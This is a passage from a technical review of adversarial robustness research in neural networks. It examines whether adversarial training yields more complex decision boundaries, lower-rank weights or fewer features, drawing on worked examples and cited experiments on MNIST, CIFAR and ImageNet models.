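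*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) goes further and argues that capacity does not bring real robustness. Wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to an optimisation-based attack devised by Carlini and Wagner. The paper suggests that larger networks have smaller gradients, which are less useful to a gradient-based attack. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network showed no such weakness when they ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss function, with an accuracy of 46.8%, against 45.8% under ordinary PGD. However, this is not the same as Carlini and Wagner's own attack, so the result doesn't settle whether wider networks are more vulnerable to it.

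Even where extra width helps, the improvement is weak evidence about the shape of the boundary, because a wide network can represent a simple boundary and may just be easier to train.

### A fragile simple rule and a robust complex one

A small example lets us consider the shape of the boundary separately from the difficulty of training. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 0.1y, where the label y is +1 or −1. The second is −2, 0 or 2 when y = +1, and −1 or 1 when y = −1.

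A threshold at zero on the first coordinate classifies every point correctly, but the margin is only 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can move a point's first coordinate from 0.1 to −0.1 and change its classification. Tilting the line doesn't help. If a straight boundary has both negative points on the correct side with a given margin, their midpoint, (−0.1, 0), has at least that margin too. The midpoint is only 0.2 from the positive point (0.1, 0), so no straight line can have a margin above 0.1 at every point.

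A classifier can instead use the second coordinate, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Every point is 0.5 from the nearest threshold, so this rule withstands the attack easily, but its boundary consists of four parallel lines instead of the fragile rule's one.

The robust rule also needs a bigger network. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single unit is enough for one threshold. Four thresholds require a score that changes sign four times along the second coordinate, so it must bend at least three times. Each unit adds at most one bend, so a network with two units leaves at least one of the five points open to attack. Adversarial training can therefore succeed here only if it produces the more complex rule.

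### Robustness beyond linear classifiers

Nakkiran (2019) proves in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that such gaps can be large. In the main construction, a "simple" classifier is a linear one, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. One coordinate predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their sum predicts it very accurately when n is large. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316. Random noise in each coordinate mostly cancels out, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000.

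The defence is to round every coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding. Since no coordinate has moved by more than 1/2, rounding undoes the attack completely. The following figures apply the two rules to different numbers of coordinates, with equal weights:

| Coordinates used | Clean accuracy, both rules | Robust accuracy, linear | Robust accuracy, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
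| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% | 51.5% |
| 101 | 58.0% | below 0.001% | 58.0% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% | 97.7% |

The linear rule becomes more accurate but more fragile as it uses more coordinates, while the rounded rule has no such trade-off. Nakkiran proves this kind of trade-off for all linear rules with weights of 0 or 1, and shows that every linear classifier has a robust error above some positive constant, however large n is.

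This affects how we interpret the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust. Nakkiran suggests that with images the limit may instead lie in the classifiers we use, because people seem to recognise images robustly. That is a reasonable assumption, though we can't test it by running PGD against a person's visual system.

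The rounded rule is simple to describe, but its boundary has many pieces. The rule takes one sentence to state, and two ReLU units per coordinate are enough to do the rounding. With three coordinates, the linear boundary is one plane, while the rounded boundary consists of six quarter-planes. With 101 coordinates, the rounded boundary has about 10³¹ flat pieces.

Mądry and colleagues found something similar in a real network. The first layer of their robust MNIST network had learned to threshold the pixels, which are mostly close to black or white. The other weights tended to be sparser, so the network also gives some support to the view that robust boundaries are simpler.

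Nakkiran concedes that rounding may seem too easy a remedy, and gives a second construction that has no easy remedy. The input contains a string of random bits z and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z), where g(z) is the label. No program running in less than exponential time can predict g(z) from z noticeably better than guessing. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z. The example with four thresholds has the same structure on a tiny scale. Nakkiran admits that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that g need only be hard for networks of the size people use.

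### A complex boundary from a simple class

The number of pieces in a boundary also differs from complexity in statistical learning theory. A standard measure there is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split some set of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen.

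In Theorem 2 of *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) use this distinction. The inputs lie in discs in the plane. Discs of one class have their centres at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and discs of the other at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. A diagonal line separates the classes, and every centre is 0.354 from it. The discs in the proof have a radius of about 0.346, so each disc comes within about 0.008 of the line.

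A second classifier rounds both coordinates to whole numbers and checks whether their sum is odd or even. Near the data its boundary looks like a staircase, and each centre is 0.5 from it. This classifier has no error under Euclidean attacks of up to 0.145. The theorem guarantees a robust error of only 0.05% for the line, but that figure is for the weakest attack considered. By the same geometry, the line's robust error at a radius of 0.145 is about 14%.

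The staircase looks more complex than the line, but its class has the lower VC dimension because it contains only one rule and its opposite. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the visual complexity comes from the representation. The boundary zigzags when plotted in coordinates, but the rule is trivial once points are described by whether their sums are odd or even. A learner that already had that representation would need very little data to find the rule.

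They then trained networks on data of this kind. Adversarial training gave the most complex boundary and the largest margins, and ordinary training gave the simplest boundary and the smallest margins. They also trained a third network in the ordinary way, but with each disc as a separate class. After they merged its classes again, its boundary complexity and margins fell between those of the other two. This is direct evidence that adversarial training can make a boundary more complex, although the comparison is based on pictures of a two-dimensional problem designed to produce the effect.

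Training on separate classes also helped on photographs. CIFAR-100 groups its fine labels into coarse ones. One ResNet-50 learned the fine labels, and its scores were then summed within each coarse group. It had lower error under attack at every radius than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the coarse labels. Neither model had adversarial training.

In another two-dimensional experiment, Sanyal and colleagues compared three ordinary networks of different widths and depths with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The classifier's boundary runs halfway between neighbouring examples of opposite classes, so it bends to fit the data. All three networks learned much simpler boundaries, which passed much closer to the data.

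### Wrong labels

The nearest-neighbour classifier is a good model of robustness only if the labels are right. It gives wrong answers in the region around a mislabelled example, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into that region. Theorem 1 of Sanyal and colleagues generalises this to every classifier that fits its training data perfectly. If the inputs form small clusters and each cluster contains a mislabelled example, every input is vulnerable to an attack as large as its cluster's diameter. With ten equally common clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 5,300 training examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example.

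Such a classifier may still do well on clean data, so some researchers call this kind of overfitting benign. In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues made a dataset from noisy copies of a single handwritten 0 and a single 1, and flipped some labels. For a range of noise rates, clean test error stayed near zero while error under attack rose sharply.

Their Theorem 3 combines wrong labels with the choice of representation. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the whole number contain an odd or even count of ones. A classifier restricted to rules of this kind can't fit the wrong labels, so it makes training errors but has no test error, clean or under attack. A classifier that may label any collection of intervals can fit every training label by cutting a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. It also has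 no clean test error, but its test error under attack is at least 10%.

This result is in tension with the view that robustness needs a more complex boundary. Here the fragile classifier has two extra boundary pieces for each isolated mislabelled point, and removing them would make it both simpler and more robust.

Adversarial training seems to resist wrong labels, but only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. Ordinary training fitted all of them. After adversarial training, the network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. It therefore still fitted about 89% of the randomised examples, including about 900 whose random label would have been correct by chance.

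Adversarially trained networks also misclassified some unusual training examples that had correct labels. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 against a Euclidean attack of radius 1 reduced clean training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and clean test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. The training images it misclassified tended to be ones that a network classifies correctly only if it was trained on them. In a two-dimensional version with discs of different sizes, adversarial training widened the margins around large discs and ignored small ones. Adversarial training can therefore make the boundary more detailed in some regions and less detailed in others.

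### Whether training finds the complex rule

Gradient descent may never find a robust rule even if one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. In the paper's synthetic data, a linear feature needs one threshold. A five-slab feature, in which the classes alternate across five regions, needs four, as does the second coordinate in the earlier example.

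One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. Opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, so a classifier that used all of them could have a Euclidean margin of about 0.7, while the linear feature alone guarantees only 0.1. To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled features between examples, which breaks their connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features had no effect. The result was the same with 249 slab features. The networks could learn the slab features when the linear feature was absent.

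The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy. When the linear feature was right only 95% of the time and each seven-slab feature was always right, fully connected networks still relied on the linear one and reached about 95% test accuracy. A search over 180 combinations of training settings didn't fix this.

Adversarial training should discourage networks from relying on simple features when more complex ones offer larger margins. To test this, Shah and colleagues built data with ten five-slab features that had small margins and ten seven-slab features that had larger ones. The five-slab features alone allowed a Euclidean margin of 0.30, and all twenty together allowed 0.62. Networks with two layers of 200 units achieved perfect robust accuracy at a training radius of 0.1 but did no better than chance at 0.2. With 1,000 units per layer, they succeeded at radii up to 0.25. In every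 successful case, the networks combined several five-slab features and ignored the seven-slab ones. At 0.30 and above, where they needed the more complex features, training failed, even with 2,000 units per layer.

Shah and colleagues blame optimisation, since the networks were large enough to represent the robust rule. Optimisation may also explain the collapsed MNIST networks. A network that gives the same answer to every input may be too small to represent the robust boundary, or gradient descent may fail to find it. The gain from 200 to 1,000 units shows that extra width can help even when the smaller network can already represent the robust rule.

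Shah and colleagues also stacked handwritten digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs, with both halves indicating the same label. Ordinary networks used only the digits. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%, and they report that the networks still ignored the photographs. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because using the photographs as well could have raised robust accuracy by at most two points.

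### From constructed data to natural images

All these constructions pair a simple, fragile feature with a complex, robust one. They prove that robustness can require a more complex boundary, and in Nakkiran's second case an enormously more complex one. The example with the hundred weak features reverses the pairing, and there adversarial training simplifies the boundary. The proofs don't establish which pairing is more common in photographs.

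Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in image datasets are well separated in pixel space. If so, a robust classifier exists for those images, one that assigns the region around each example to that example's class. But separation doesn't determine how many pieces the boundary needs. The two classes in the disc example are well separated, and so are two distant clusters that a straight line would divide robustly.

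The capacity experiments use natural images, but they vary the size of the network, which affects optimisation as well as the boundaries the network can represent. The 2025 experiments in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* are more direct evidence, because robustness to most attacks tended to rise with the model's complexity. But a trend among trained models doesn't rule out a simpler robust classifier.

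## Does adversarial training lower the rank of the weights?

Rank is easier to check than the shape of the boundary, because anyone with a network's weights can calculate their singular values. In 2019, Langenberg and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices in two small networks. Studies of larger image networks mostly suggest the opposite, so a robust network may not need low-rank weights.

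### The two small networks

The smaller of the two networks classified MNIST digits with five hidden layers of 20 units each. The other classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides filters across the image, here 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and each filter applies the same weights at every position. After ordinary training, Langenberg and colleagues trained each network further on adversarial examples with a radius of 0.05, using either a one-step attack or 20 steps of PGD.

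Effective rank here is the nuclear norm of a weight matrix divided by its Frobenius norm. Effective sparsity is the sum of the matrix's absolute entries divided by its Frobenius norm, and it falls as the matrix becomes sparser. In the MNIST network, adversarial training lowered both measures for some of the matrices. The change was clearest in the first matrix (20 rows by 784 columns), which looked like random noise after ordinary training but showed strongly correlated patterns after adversarial training. In the Fashion-MNIST network, both convolutional layers became much sparser, but the effective rank of the second fell only slightly. Training with PGD lowered that layer's effective rank more than training with the one-step attack did.

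The graphs of these results have no error bars, and the possible range of effective rank is small. By this formula, a matrix with 20 rows can't have an effective rank above √20, or about 4.5.

The additional training may also have helped lower the rank. On MNIST, adversarial training with PGD raised clean accuracy from 95.1% to 96.9%, which suggests that the original network had not finished learning. Ordinary training, without an attacker, can lower rank too. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that in networks without non-linear functions, gradient descent on linearly separable data drives every weight matrix towards rank 1.

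Langenberg and colleagues also claimed the converse, that sparse, low-rank weights make a network more robust. To test this, they trained the networks without adversarial examples but with penalties on the weights: an ℓ1 penalty for sparsity, a nuclear-norm penalty for low rank, and a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the product of all the weight matrices. Robustness improved substantially. In the convolutional network, it improved further as they strengthened the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer. But no combination of penalties made the networks as robust as adversarial training did, and they concluded that rank and sparsity don't fully explain why adversarial training works.

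The stronger penalties also lowered clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST it was 90.4% after ordinary training, 89.2% with the ℓ1 penalty alone, and between 84.0% and 86.2% with the nuclear-norm penalty added. Adversarial training with PGD gave 86.4%. Lower accuracy can distort the robustness comparison, which uses the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images whose label changes under attack. When a penalty makes the network misclassify difficult images, those images drop out of the calculation, and the fooling ratio can fall even if the remaining images are no harder to attack.

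A nuclear-norm penalty also makes the weights smaller overall. In networks like these, smaller weights can make the output less sensitive to the input, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from low rank.

### Directions the data never use

Theorem 1 in the same paper, which is about linear classifiers, gives one reason why low rank could help. Suppose all the data lie in a subspace, a flat region through the origin with fewer dimensions than the input space, and let Q be the matrix that projects inputs onto it. Applying Q before the classifier is equivalent to replacing its weights w with Qw. The projection doesn't move the data, so clean accuracy stays the same. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack stays the same or rises, provided that the effective sparsity of Qw is no greater than that of w.

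An ℓ∞ attack lowers the signed score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so to prove the theorem it is enough to show that the ℓ1 norm of Qw is no larger than that of w. The ℓ1 norm is the effective sparsity multiplied by the Euclidean length. A projection never lengthens a vector, and the theorem assumes that the effective sparsity doesn't rise, so the ℓ1 norm can't rise either. The printed proof reverses the inequality in this assumption, but the theorem as stated is correct.

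For example, suppose that the data consist of two points in 101 dimensions. The point with label +1 is at 1 on the first axis, the point with label −1 is at −1 on the same axis, and all their other coordinates are zero. Let the classifier have a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on each of the other hundred:

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score on clean data | 1 | 1 |
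| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 | 1 |
| Effective sparsity | 11/√2 = 7.78 | 1 |
| Worst signed score at ε = 0.1 | 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

Both classifiers label the clean data perfectly, but the attack makes only the unprojected one misclassify. The hundred small weights have no effect on clean data, but they let the attacker change the classifier's output through a hundred extra coordinates. Q has rank 1 here, while the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, has rank 101.

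Langenberg and colleagues say that the condition on effective sparsity isn't very demanding. When the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes, as here, the projection only sets some weights to zero, so the ℓ1 norm can't rise and robustness can't fall. In other subspaces, the condition can fail and the projection can reduce robustness. Suppose the data are at (2, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, −1), and w = (1, 0, 0). The projected weights are (⅔, ⅓, ⅓), which give the same clean score of 2 but raise the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 4/3. The original classifier withstands any radius below 2, while the projected one fails at 1.5. Projection can't reduce robustness to a Euclidean attack, because only the Euclidean length of the weights matters and projection can't increase it.

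Ordinary training can produce weights like those in the 101-dimensional example. In a linear classifier, each training example changes the weights in proportion to its own coordinates, so if a coordinate is always zero, its weight keeps its random starting value. Adversarial training perturbs that coordinate away from zero, and the resulting updates push the unused weight towards zero. This may explain part of what happened to the first layer of the MNIST network, since some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image.

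Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this idea to networks with one hidden layer. Let the inputs have d coordinates, and let ℓ be the number of dimensions outside the data's subspace. Only the first layer learns. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies inside the subspace, and the part of the weights outside keeps its random starting value. If k of the m hidden units are active on an input, then with high probability the gradient of the score in the unused directions has a length of at least

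√(kℓ / (2md))

With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the bound is about 0.47. If these proportions stay fixed, the bound doesn't shrink as the input dimension d grows, while the length of a typical input grows as √d. A perturbation that is tiny compared with the input can therefore change the score a lot without making the input look more like the other class.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that such a perturbation can flip the network's answer, and that its direction, apart from its sign, is the same for every input in the subspace. However, this theorem requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. For a network with 20 hidden units and 784 inputs, it would require several thousand unused dimensions, which is impossible because there can't be more unused dimensions than inputs. Melamed and colleagues consider this requirement a limitation of the proof,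 and the bound on the gradient doesn't depend on it.

Smaller starting weights and ordinary weight decay help even without adversarial training. Weight decay multiplies the unused part of the weights by the same factor, slightly below 1, at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, less than 1% of the unused part is left after 50,000 steps. In 2023 experiments with a three-layer network, smaller starting weights increased the perturbation that an attack needed, but made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay inside the data's subspace. This kind of simplification therefore protects against only some attacks.

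Real images fit the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and 98 directions do so in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values per image. The theory also doesn't cover data on a curved surface.

This account makes Langenberg's result plausible but doesn't imply that it holds in general. Random weights in unused directions raise a matrix's rank and make the network fragile, and adversarial training removes them. If weight decay has already removed them, adversarial training has much less to remove.

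### Raising and lowering the rank of ResNet-18

Goldblum and colleagues tested both of Langenberg's claims in 2019 on larger networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once against 7 steps of PGD with a radius of 8/255. During 15 additional epochs, they changed the rank of the weights with two procedures:

- RankMin periodically sets every singular value below a threshold to zero and then retrains the network.
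- RankMax periodically lowers every singular value above a ceiling to that ceiling and then retrains the network.

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 has an effective rank of 1.28 by the norm ratio. RankMin with a threshold of 2 changes the values to 10, 0, 0, 0, which lowers the effective rank to 1. RankMax with a ceiling of 2 changes the original values to 2, 1, 1, 1, which raises it to 1.89. Goldblum and colleagues plotted the effective rank of every filter and confirmed that both procedures worked as intended.

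The robust accuracies below are against 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 94.66% | 0.00% | 31.98% |
| Ordinary | Raised | 93.66% | 0.00% | 22.01% |
| Ordinary | Lowered | 94.44% | 0.00% | 31.53% |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 79.37% | 35.38% | 74.27% |
| Adversarial | Raised | 80.00% | 35.55% | 74.92% |
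| Adversarial | Lowered | 78.34% | 33.68% | 73.19% |

Lowering the rank of the ordinary network didn't make it more robust, which contradicts Langenberg's converse claim. Raising the rank of the adversarially trained network didn't make it less robust, so robustness doesn't require low-rank weights. The network with raised rank did best, as Goldblum and colleagues emphasise, but its lead over plain adversarial training was 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images. The table gives a single figure for each network, without error bars, so the lead could easily be chance.

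Their other experiments help to separate chance from a real effect. They repeated the procedure on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on a version of ResNet-18 without skip connections, the links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The figures below are changes in robust accuracy at 8/255, in points, compared with plain adversarial training:

| Network and data | Rank raised | Rank lowered |
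|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.17 | −1.70 |
| Without skip connections, CIFAR-10 | +0.50 | −1.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Without skip connections, CIFAR-100 | +0.10 | −0.85 |

Raising the rank had no consistent effect, but lowering it reduced robust accuracy every time. The loss was small, and clean accuracy also fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points in those networks, so RankMin may have slightly damaged them, with too little retraining for them to recover. Even so, none of the four comparisons is evidence that low rank helps.

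One result fits poorly with Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that rank hardly matters. When they raised the rank of the ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 1/255 fell by 10 points, and by 12.5 points in the version without skip connections. On CIFAR-100 the losses were only 0.6 and 2.0 points. A possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output to a standard spread. After RankMax has weakened the strong directions, this rescaling can amplify the weak ones, including directions that carry little information about the class. But this is a guess, and the adversarially trained networks had no comparable loss.

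### Why the two studies disagree

Adversarial training could tend to lower the rank of the weights even if robustness doesn't depend on low rank. The RankMax experiment is good evidence against dependence, since networks with raised rank stayed about as robust, but it is weaker evidence on whether adversarial training tends to lower rank. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence on that question is a set of plots of the ranks after ordinary and adversarial training. They interpret the plots as showing that robust networks need not have low-rank weights, but they don't report an average difference.

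Network size could explain much of the conflict. A layer of 20 units can represent only a few directions, and adversarial training may remove some of them. ResNet-18 has hundreds of channels in its later layers, so it can keep both fragile and robust directions. The training schedules also differ. Langenberg and colleagues briefly adapted networks that had already learned the task, whereas Goldblum and colleagues trained adversarially from the start, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

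The two studies also apply the same rank formula to different matrices. For a convolutional layer, Langenberg and colleagues flatten each filter into a row and stack the rows. The second layer of their network has 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in 32 channels, so its matrix has 32 rows and 288 columns. Goldblum and colleagues use the full operator, a much larger matrix that maps the layer's whole input to its whole output.

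Langenberg and colleagues justify using the smaller matrix by treating the image as a set of patches that don't overlap. Each singular value of the small matrix then appears in the full operator once for each patch. This multiplies the norm ratio by the square root of the number of patches, so the two effective ranks differ, although they state that the ranks are the same. The factor is the same for every network with the same layers, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between those networks.

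Overlapping patches cause a more serious problem. For example, suppose two filters each cover three neighbouring pixels on a ring of eight. One copies the middle pixel, with weights 0, 1, 0, and the other averages all three. Each filter flattens to a single row, so both have an effective rank of 1. The copying filter's full operator is the identity matrix, which has an effective rank of √8, about 2.83. The averaging filter blurs fine detail, so some of its full operator's singular values are small, and the operator's effective rank is 2.38. If adversarial training made filters smoother, it could therefore lower the effective rank of the full operator without changing that of the flattened matrix.

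Given these differences, both sets of measurements could be correct. But Langenberg's result covers only two small networks, and I don't think it supports a general claim that adversarial training leads to low-rank weights.

### The filters of 71 robust models

A larger comparison supports this doubt. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 publicly available robust models with 13 architectures. For comparison, they trained a network with each architecture in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used existing ordinary models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The robust models had more than 600 million filters of 3 by 3 weights in total.

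They treated each filter as a point in nine dimensions and looked for the directions along which the filters varied most. A single direction accounted for 67% of the variance in ordinary models and 39% in robust models, where the rest was spread more evenly. The variance shares are proportional to squared singular values, so we can put them into Langenberg's formula. This gives an effective rank of about 2.3 for the ordinary filters and 2.6 for the robust ones, out of a maximum of 3. By this measure, the filters of robust models are less alike than those of ordinary models.

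This is the rank of a collection of small filter shapes, not of a whole layer. Gavrikov and Keuper also compared filterbanks, each containing all the weights that produce one output channel. If a layer's filterbanks are orthogonal and equally long, all the singular values of the flattened matrix are equal and its effective rank is maximal. Robust models generally had filterbanks that were closer to orthogonal, especially in the deeper layers. But the measure sets all filterbanks to the same length, so it would not detect a fall in rank caused by a few filterbanks growing much longer than the rest.

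The robust models were also less sparse, meaning that fewer of their filters had only near-zero weights. Langenberg and colleagues measured sparsity by individual weights instead and found that robust models were more sparse.

The first layer did not follow the trend towards variety. In nearly all the robust models, many of its filters took a weighted sum of the central pixel's colours and ignored the other pixels. With ReLU units, such filters can act as thresholds that remove small perturbations, much like those in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. If a first layer had only such filters, its flattened matrix would have a rank of at most 3, one for each colour, instead of up to 27. Langenberg and colleagues saw the largest fall in rank in the first layer of their MNIST network. Adversarial training may therefore simplify the first layer while making later ones more varied.

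Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a large network has more capacity than ordinary classification needs, which leaves many filters nearly useless, and that the harder adversarial task uses those filters. The difference between robust and ordinary filters was largest on CIFAR-10, smaller on CIFAR-100 and almost absent on ImageNet, which fits this explanation. But the ImageNet models were also smaller and less robust. Some of the robust models were trained on extra data that the ordinary models didn't have, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Varied filters also aren't enough to make a model robust, since ordinary ImageNet models have them too.

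### Effective dimensionality and other quantities

Some results that seem to support the low-rank view concern something other than the weight matrices. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, report that networks with lower effective dimensionality tend to be more robust. They calculate this quantity from the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, using the loss on test data. If the Hessian has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and z is a positive constant, then

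effective dimensionality = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the total, and one much smaller adds nearly 0. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about 2. The total is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably affects the loss. A network with full-rank weight matrices can still have a low effective dimensionality if its loss is flat in most directions. In their experiments, larger networks usually had a lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones of the same family.

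Khachaturov and Mullins compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training in ResNet-18 and two wider networks. Ordinary training gave the highest effective dimensionality in nearly every case. The percentages they report, however, are for adversarial weight perturbation, an addition that perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training:

| Network | With weight perturbation | With weight perturbation and extra data |
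|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −24.0% | −29.3% |
| WRN-28 | −23.2% | −30.4% |
| WRN-34 | −19.1% | −31.3% |

These are average changes relative to a "baseline" that Khachaturov and Mullins don't define. It could be ordinary training, or the same training method without weight perturbation. They give no percentage for adversarial training alone. Weight perturbation directly discourages a loss that rises steeply as the weights change, so one would expect it to lower this measure. The table can't show how much the attack on the inputs contributes to the drop.

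Khachaturov and Mullins's evidence linking effective dimensionality to robustness is also only a correlation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause. In their adversarial training experiments, a straight line explained at least 73% of the variation in robustness for each network, but only after they removed outliers. Among ordinary models, the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR didn't follow the trend.

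The Jacobian describes how a network responds to small changes in a particular input. Its singular values don't necessarily follow those of the weight matrices. In 2019, Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian's singular values. They also tried penalizing the largest singular value of each weight matrix, but this left the Jacobian's singular values almost the same as after ordinary training.

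*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) examined representations rather than weights, looking at how the hidden layers of ResNet-50 respond when an ImageNet photograph is altered in several ways. It measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the alterations used in data augmentation, stable rank generally fell slightly as the radius used in adversarial training grew. But adversarial training better preserved the differences between noisy versions of an image, so even the direction of the change depends on which inputs one compares.

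### Low rank in newer networks

Research from 2025 is mainly about how low rank affects robustness, rather than whether adversarial training lowers rank. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that low rank can make a network more fragile. They compare matrices with the same Frobenius norm. If a matrix has a norm of 10 and a hundred equal singular values, each value is 1. If it has only four equal singular values, each is 5, so an attacker who finds one of those four directions can change the layer's output five times as much with a perturbation of the same size.

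Barsbey and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on how sensitive a whole network can be, which accounts for how well the strong directions of successive layers line up. An upper bound alone can't prove that a network is fragile, but their experiments on several datasets and architectures showed the predicted loss of robustness. The loss appeared regardless of how the weights became compressible, and it persisted under adversarial training. This is consistent with Goldblum's RankMin results, in which lowering the rank reduced robust accuracy by one or two points.

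The same idea motivated some early defences. *Parseval Networks* (2017) kept the weight matrices nearly orthonormal to improve robustness. All their singular values were therefore close to 1, which gave the matrices almost the highest possible effective rank. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training with weight decay produced many singular values near zero.

*Decomposed Trust* found the opposite relation in language models, where replacing the weights with low-rank approximations reduced the loss of accuracy under attack. The paper's explanation relies on the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If a layer's singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing the ones lowers the condition number of what remains from 10 to 1, but the largest value is still 10, so the layer's worst-case sensitivity doesn't change. Barsbey's comparison holds the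 norm fixed, so the largest value rises as the rank falls. The two arguments therefore describe different ways of lowering rank, and neither implies that every low-rank network is robust or fragile.

Which directions a network loses also matters. In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay removes directions that the data never use, and the network becomes more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a case where weight decay may do harm. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. With stronger weight decay, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 effectively used far fewer than its 384 available dimensions. Interference increased because the network still needed its features but had fewer dimensions in which to separate them. An attacker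 can exploit this interference.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the rank of the weights in large networks with and without adversarial training. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still relied on Langenberg's small networks for the claim that adversarial training lowers rank, though they said the relation between rank and robustness depends on context. Elimadi (2026) compared two copies of GPT-2 Small, one of them robust, but examined activations and features rather than the rank of the weights.

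## Does it leave a network with fewer features?

The rank of a weight matrix limits how many independent directions a layer can use, but not how many features it can represent, because a network can store several features in overlapping directions. A robust network could therefore have fewer features without having lower-rank weights. In small models built to study the question, adversarial training removes features. In image networks, the result depends on the layer, the width of the network and the difficulty of the task, and some networks end up with more features.

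### Superposition

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. A layer with n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than n features in that layer, their directions can't all be perpendicular, and this overlap is called superposition.

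For example, suppose a layer has 100 units and represents 101 features. Each of the first 100 features has its own unit, and the last has a direction of length 1 with an entry of 0.1 on every unit. The network reads how active a feature is by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. When only one of the first 100 features is active, with strength 1, the reading for the last feature is 0.1 instead of 0. Such false readings are called interference. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.4 removes them as long as no more than four of the first 100 features are fully active at once.

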